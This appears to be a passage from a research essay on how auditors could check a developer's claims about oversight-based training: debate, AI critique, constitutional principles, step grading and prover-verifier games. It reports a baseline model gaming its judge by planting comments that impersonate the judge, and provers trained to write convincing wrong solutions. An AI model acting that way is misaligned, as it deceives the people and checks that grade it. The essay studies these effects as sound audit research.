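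The baseline model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy eventually fell. The debate-trained model didn't develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed near that peak.

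A simpler process could produce most of these effects. Rewarding solutions with a program that checked the final answer gave a peak accuracy of 77.3%. A developer using only the lone judge could stop training near the peak, though it would need some problems with known answers to find that point. Finding judge impersonation in a finished model would therefore be good evidence against a claim that it was trained with debate, but not finding it would be only weak evidence for the claim. Kenton and colleagues did find in preliminary experiments that one simpler substitute, debating against a critic that didn't learn, was no better than using the lone judge.

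The accuracy figures come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer checker. Even if every debate run had beaten every baseline run, complete separation would occur by chance with probability 2/35 (about 0.057). The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, so debate may not be responsible for the whole difference.

The critic's role may leave a more distinctive trace. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. An auditor could give a finished model correct solutions with a similar prompt and count how often it confirms them. There is no particular reason to expect the same habit in a model trained only to solve problems, with the debates ignored. But the habit could also be missing from a model that was really trained with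 debate, because the developer used a separate critic or because later training removed it. Nobody seems to have measured how common the habit is among models trained in other ways.

A developer could also claim to have used a long debate when a shorter procedure would have given similar labels. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared judges' verdicts on programming and logic problems but did not train a model on those verdicts. Each of the five pairs of models they used had a strong debater and a weaker judge. Debate raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, compared with letting only the solver defend its answer, and made no measurable difference in the other two.

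Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. If a developer announced several rounds of debate but used only one critique, an auditor might find no difference in the model. But judges with equal scores can make different mistakes, so the models they train might still differ. Rebuttals may also matter more during training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, adding a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy.

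### AI-assisted critique and written principles

With AI-assisted critique, a person makes the final judgment after reading a model's comments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) says the ideal experiment for measuring its effect would train one model on labels from assisted contractors and another on labels from unassisted ones, but omits it because of the cost. The paper assumes that catching more bugs in the training data will lead to a better model, so it gives auditors no measured effect to look for.

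The paper also warns that AI critics may introduce consistent biases, and these biases could help an auditor. For example, if critics often complained about harmless details in code, a model trained on the resulting labels might write unusually defensive code. But an AI critic working alone could pass on the same bias for less money, so the habit wouldn't show that people had made the judgments.

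In constitution-based feedback, an AI judge compares answers using written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) provides some evidence that a judge's instructions affect the model's habits. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless response, which probably favored evasive answers and led reward models trained on that data to reward evasiveness. A less evasive model is therefore consistent with constitution-based feedback, but a developer might get the same result by giving human labelers better instructions.

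The content of the principles can also be hard to infer. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a model trained with one general principle, about what is good for humanity. Crowdworkers rated it nearly as harmless as a model trained specifically for harmlessness, and both models had the same helpfulness data. An auditor therefore couldn't infer from an overall harmlessness score which principles the judge applied. Recovering the text of the principles wouldn't be enough either, as the case of Claude's character document showed.

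Imitation can also match the benefits of AI feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) trained several open models with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts. They then ran DPO on the remaining prompts, with GPT-4 or Claude as the judge choosing the better answers. This could raise the rate at which an AI evaluator preferred a model's answers by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But SFT on the judge's own answers did as well or better for every base model tested.

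An auditor couldn't use such a score to show that AI feedback was used. The experiment imitated the judge rather than a model trained under it, and it measured only a general preference for the answers. A test of the judge's particular preferences might still have distinguished the models.

### Step-by-step grading

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared step-by-step grading with a judge that needs less human labor. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school math problems. For step-by-step grading, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and a reward model learned to predict which steps were correct. The other judge was a reward model trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right.

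The table gives the share of problems with wrong final answers and the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contained a reasoning error. For every problem, each system chose from 96 attempts, either by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training after SFT | How the system chose | Reasoning errors | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
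| Keep solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Step reward model | Step reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The costly and cheap reward models had almost the same effect. People checked 200 correctly answered problems per system, so the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% amounts to less than one problem. An auditor would need about 34,000 solutions from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The cheap reward model had apparently learned to judge reasoning, because its scores agreed more closely with human labels for each step than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The first two rows show how much of the improvement can come from choosing among attempts, so an auditor should check whether the developer's claim is about the model or the whole system.

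Step grading can have a much larger effect when the alternative is checking only the final answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. Training with a reward model that scored the whole solution against a problem-specific rubric reduced these jumps by 71% compared with outcome-only training. The share of problems from a 2024 competition that the model solved with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

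An auditor who found few unexplained jumps would have some evidence that the reasoning affected the reward. But Uesato and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model trained on final answers might also reduce these jumps. Mang and colleagues argue that general step graders can miss these flaws, so problem-specific rubrics may be harder to replace. However, they compared their method with outcome checking, so their results don't show whether a single general-purpose judge could do as well.

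How many labels step grading changes depends on the problems and on whether each label covers a step or a whole solution. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. In solutions with correct final answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with incorrect answers, 49.9% of the steps were right. A grader that scored only the final answer would mislabel all of these steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that correct answers and valid reasoning almost always went together on MATH-500, another set of math problems. A developer who graded whole solutions to problems like those would change few labels by checking the reasoning.

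### Prover–verifier training

Prover–verifier training rewards a model for solutions that a smaller model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small verifier first learned to predict whether solutions to school math problems were correct. A larger prover then learned two roles. It received the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. The researchers repeated both steps over several rounds, adding the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data.

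Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder to judge. With prover–verifier training, the helpful solutions stayed about as easy to judge as the initial model's. The prover also solved many more problems than it had at the start, though fewer than the prover trained only for correctness.

Clear solutions are therefore weak evidence of this method, since the initial model wrote them too. Clear solutions together with improved accuracy are stronger evidence, but a developer could get both in other ways. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The combined system was 56.9% accurate, almost the same as the solver alone at 57.0%, while a single model trained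 in the usual prover–verifier game reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

A developer using such a system could offer clear solutions even though the solver's weights had no trace of the game. The developer could also run SFT on the rewritten solutions, and the resulting model might be hard to distinguish from one trained by playing the game.

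An auditor could use the sneaky role to help identify imitation, by asking the finished model for incorrect but convincing solutions and measuring how often they fool a small verifier. A model that had learned only from helpful solutions would probably be less skilled at this. Kirchner and colleagues found that contractors became worse at judging sneaky solutions over successive rounds, although they call this part of the study a pilot with design flaws. However, the developer could remove the model's skill at writing such solutions before release, and would have good reasons to do so.

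### Testing where the judges disagree

An auditor would have the best chance of telling the genuine method from its substitute by using prompts on which the two would reward different answers. The auditor would run both judges on many pairs of answers and keep the pairs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 4% of pairs, the auditor would need about 4,850 pairs to find 194 disagreements. The auditor would then measure how often the finished model favors the answer that the genuine method would reward. The developer shouldn't see these prompts beforehand, since it could train the model to pass.

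Suppose that a model trained with the cheap judge would favor that answer 50% of the time, and that the audited model does so 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the two-sided 5% level, the auditor needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx194$$

prompts. This is a small number, but the formula assumes that the 50% rate is known exactly. To estimate it, the auditor has to train comparison models with the cheap judge, using the same starting checkpoint, prompts and settings, and their rates will vary from run to run.

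This variation between reruns can make the test miss a real difference. With 194 prompts, the sampling error is about 3.6 percentage points. If reruns have a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined error is about 5.4, so a 10-point difference is only 1.9 standard deviations, just below the usual threshold. Adding prompts could raise that to at most 2.5. If reruns had a standard deviation of 6 points, the maximum would be 1.7, and no number of prompts would be enough. The auditor also has to estimate the variation between reruns. The rank test used for weight differences requires at least 19 comparison runs to reach the 5% level.

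An auditor could use the test to tell full use of the method from token use, but would find it much harder to tell token use from none. If the method's effect is proportional to the number of labels changed, using it on a random 5% of the data would raise the rate only from 50% to 50.5%. Distinguishing full use from 5% coverage would then take about 215 prompts, hardly more than before. Distinguishing 5% coverage from no use would take about 78,000, even if results didn't vary between runs. The rate also depends on settings such as $\beta$, so an auditor couldn't convert it directly into an estimate of coverage. A model that imitated one trained with the method might also reach 60%. To rule that out, the auditor would need training records or a trace such as the critic's stubbornness.

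The choice of prompts matters too. If the genuine method only recognizes correct answers more often, any training that makes the model more capable could raise its rate of correct answers. Prompts that reveal the method's characteristic mistakes would provide better evidence. For example, the critic in the debate experiment learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. If these complaints sometimes persuaded the judge, the solver might learn to state such assumptions even when they were obvious. Kenton and colleagues don't report whether it did, but an auditor could check for the habit in debate-trained models and in comparison models.

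An auditor without access to the judges could try to infer the reward from the model's behavior. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a model's outputs as demonstrations and looks for a reward function that explains them. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) assigns probabilities to a range of possible rewards, so the auditor can see how much remains uncertain. *IR³* (2026) searches the reconstructed reward for features linked to reward hacking. These methods could suggest prompts for a targeted test, but they don't recover the judge that assigned the reward.

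Researchers could test auditors by training five groups of models from one checkpoint. The first group would be trained with genuine debate, the second with a lone judge, the third with debate on only 5% of the data, the fourth with debate whose verdicts are ignored, and the fifth to imitate a debate-trained model. Auditors would then try to identify each model's group. The group with ignored verdicts would serve as a control, because its training is effectively the same as the lone-judge group's. If auditors could reliably tell those two groups apart, they would have to be using some accidental difference between the runs.
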